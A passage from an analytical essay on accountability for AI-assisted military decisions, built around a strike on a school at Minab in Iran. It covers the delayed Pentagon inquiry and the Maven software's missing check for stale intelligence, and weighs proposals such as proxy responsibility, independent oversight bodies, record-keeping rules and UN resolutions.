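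In October, officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November elections. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete and so could delay the deadline. The report was still unpublished in late October.

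On the evidence so far, the state's responsibility is the best supported, because it does not depend on finding out which official had the 2019 note. Political responsibility is also fairly clear. Hegseth chose to cut the civilian-harm teams. According to DeCamp, a resolution to impeach him, introduced by Representative Thomas Massie, cites those cuts and the school. The moral and criminal responsibility of the officers involved depends on records the government has kept secret.

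### From a wrong target to a decision for war

The error at Minab happened after Trump had decided to attack, so the school's place on the target list did not cause the war. A perfect list would not have justified the war either. The UN mission dealt with the legality of the war and the error separately. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 March that the mission considered the American and Israeli attacks contrary to the UN Charter, a judgement that did not depend on any error about a school.

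The decision for war has some bearing on the error. Officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day reduced the time for finalising targets. The leaders who set that schedule share responsibility for the conditions in which their officers worked, even if none of them had heard of Minab. The case provides no evidence, however, that a target list contributed to the decision for war.

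A similar failure could still occur in advice on whether to use force. An old judgement about an adversary's intentions might remain in a database while a dissenting note is stored in another system, and officials might assume that the software would detect the conflict. It would be much harder, though, to show afterwards that the advice was wrong. Anyone can verify that a building was a school, but Müller and colleagues point out that a decision to start a war is almost impossible to falsify, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

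### Naming someone in advance

Several scholars have proposed ways to ensure that someone remains responsible. Mitja Sienknecht, who co-wrote the work on integrators, has proposed "proxy responsibility", under which a person or institution accepts responsibility for the outputs of a system that cannot bear it. Sienknecht would support this with a body to oversee the use of AI in decisions on force. In the depot case, before the attribution software entered use, a minister might sign a statement accepting responsibility for any strike that relied on it.

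The proposal deals well with political responsibility, because parliament would know whom to summon. It also gives the minister a reason to ask about testing before the first crisis. It cannot assign criminal guilt, because nobody can take on a state of mind they did not have. Governments might also choose a convenient proxy, such as a mid-ranking official, although the role is fair only if the person holding it has the power to reject the software.

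Minab suggests that the oversight body should also be independent of the defence secretary. The civilian-harm teams already had relevant expertise, but their review was not mandatory and a defence secretary could nearly abolish them. An oversight body that depended on the same minister would be just as easy to remove. The oversight body would need a basis in law, a budget that the executive cannot cut alone, and access to the data as well as the finished recommendation. A body with that access might have discovered that the analyst's note could not reach the targeting database.

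According to the work on integrators, they could have prevented some of this. Müller and colleagues want integrators involved from the first discussions, so that developers learn how people will use a system and users learn what it can do. They compare AI with military codes, which may be mathematically sound even when the people using them give the secret away. Japanese forces kept reusing the same codeword for Midway, which let American codebreakers work out in 1942 that Japan was planning to attack the island. Better training might have prevented that mistake.

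This closely fits the misunderstanding about Maven. Somebody needed either to tell Central Command that the software did not check for stale intelligence or to add that check. Bloomberg reported that former senior officers worked for Palantir inside the command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. That is a narrower task than making sure its users understand it. But an integrator who sees the problem may have no power to delay a war the president has ordered, so responsibility should increase with the integrator's authority. Otherwise the integrator becomes one more person to blame in place of the leader.

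### Records, minimum standards and institutional memory

All of these proposals depend on records. Sarah Logan, a scholar of international relations, has suggested using rules of evidence when records are missing. In many legal systems, a judge may draw an unfavourable conclusion about a party that destroys or withholds a document it ought to produce. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because the events had taken place in waters under Albania's exclusive control.

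Applied to AI, such a rule might let investigators presume that nobody properly checked a recommendation if the government cannot show how long an official spent on it or what the official checked. This would give governments a strong reason to keep good logs. The rule suits compensation claims and parliamentary inquiries, where the state has to answer. It would be unfair in a criminal trial, because an officer should not go to prison for the ministry's missing files. Governments also have some legitimate secrets, so a judge or committee with security clearance would have to look at the records before drawing any conclusion from the government's failure to publish them.

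Osonde Osoba, who has written on AI in military decisions, proposes a minimum governance standard. A minimum is practical because governments that disagree about much else may accept a short list of duties. For a system that recommends strikes, the list might include a named owner, a visible date on every piece of evidence, a record of rejected recommendations, and a test of whether corrections in one database reach the others. The process behind the Minab strike would have failed that last test.

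Organisations tend to treat minimum standards as sufficient. The Minab site went through a targeting process with several stages of review, which on paper probably exceeded what many minimum standards would require. Listing the existing checks would miss the problem, so an auditor would need to test whether they work, for instance by planting an outdated classification in the database and seeing whether anyone notices.

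Another concern is that AI could gradually weaken states' ability to learn restraint. States learn restraint partly as institutions. When they break a rule, other states and their own citizens condemn them, and they change their procedures to make another violation less likely. If AI takes over more of the analysis, there may be no officials left who remember why a procedure exists, while the models continue to work from patterns in old data. The state might then become worse at practising restraint while still declaring its commitment to it.

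The Minab case partly supports this fear. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. That was institutional learning, and a defence secretary later undid it. AI played no part in that reversal. Palantir's new checking function shows that software can spread a correction quickly. But if the company fixes the program while the Pentagon withholds its inquiry, the tool will improve and officers elsewhere will learn little about why the system failed. The danger is therefore real, though the best current example of it has political causes.

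Renic's proposal that governments should protect time for deliberation is the simplest to apply to Minab, because a school does not move. The United States had also chosen when the war would start, so taking an extra day to check fixed targets would have been much less of a disadvantage than if it had been responding to an unexpected attack. Spending ten minutes searching for public information about each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken analysts about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for twenty people.

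Delay is riskier when a missile launcher may leave by morning, and it achieves nothing if officials spend it waiting for the same software to finish. Renic's argument also mainly concerns larger questions than whether a building is a school. Leaders need time to ask what a strike is for and what they will do if the adversary hits back. No number of target checks would have provided that time, and a leader who has already decided may treat a compulsory delay as a formality. Even so, a required pause clearly helps establish responsibility, because an official who had a day to object cannot later say there was no time.

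### Why international talks have concentrated on weapons

International rules could in principle require some of these safeguards, but governments have paid far more attention to autonomous weapons than to software that advises on whether to use force. Erskine and Miller describe a "prevailing preoccupation" among scholars and policymakers with AI in the conduct of war, and call for a shift "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". They think discussions of regulation conspicuously neglect AI's role in decisions to use force.

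Diplomats have understandable reasons for paying more attention to weapons that choose their own targets than to AI that advises leaders. Such weapons are easy to picture, and their victims are easy to identify. The main UN talks on them take place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, so the diplomats there have a mandate to discuss weapons. Advice to a cabinet is secret, and few governments would let rivals inspect how their leaders decide on war. AI advice also seems less urgent because a person still makes the decision. It is also hard to define what a treaty would cover, since the same program may summarise trade statistics and estimate an adversary's intentions.

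Existing law has a similar limit. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Müller and colleagues suggest that AI systems for decisions on the resort to force should undergo the same review. The proposal is attractive as policy, but Article 36 may not require it, because a forecast that helps a cabinet decide whether to fight is not obviously a means or method of warfare. Müller and colleagues also concede that a review cannot fully determine in advance how such a system will behave.

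In December 2024, the UN General Assembly widened the discussion with resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to AI in the military domain. The reference to the Charter is useful because the Charter governs the resort to force. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which put decision support on the agenda. A follow-up resolution in December 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Governments can use this process to raise the subject, but neither resolution obliges any state to test, record or disclose the AI advice its leaders receive.

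A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, has also addressed more than weapons. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which called for human involvement in both informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. Support proved fragile at the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

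A workable rule on AI advice about force would probably have to start with record-keeping. States could promise to preserve the recommendation, the evidence behind it and the name of the person who accepted it, and to show these records to an authorised domestic body after any use of force. They would not have to reveal their methods to an adversary. Other governments could not easily verify that a state had kept this promise, but its own legislature or courts could. The promise would apply equally to one missile and to an invasion.
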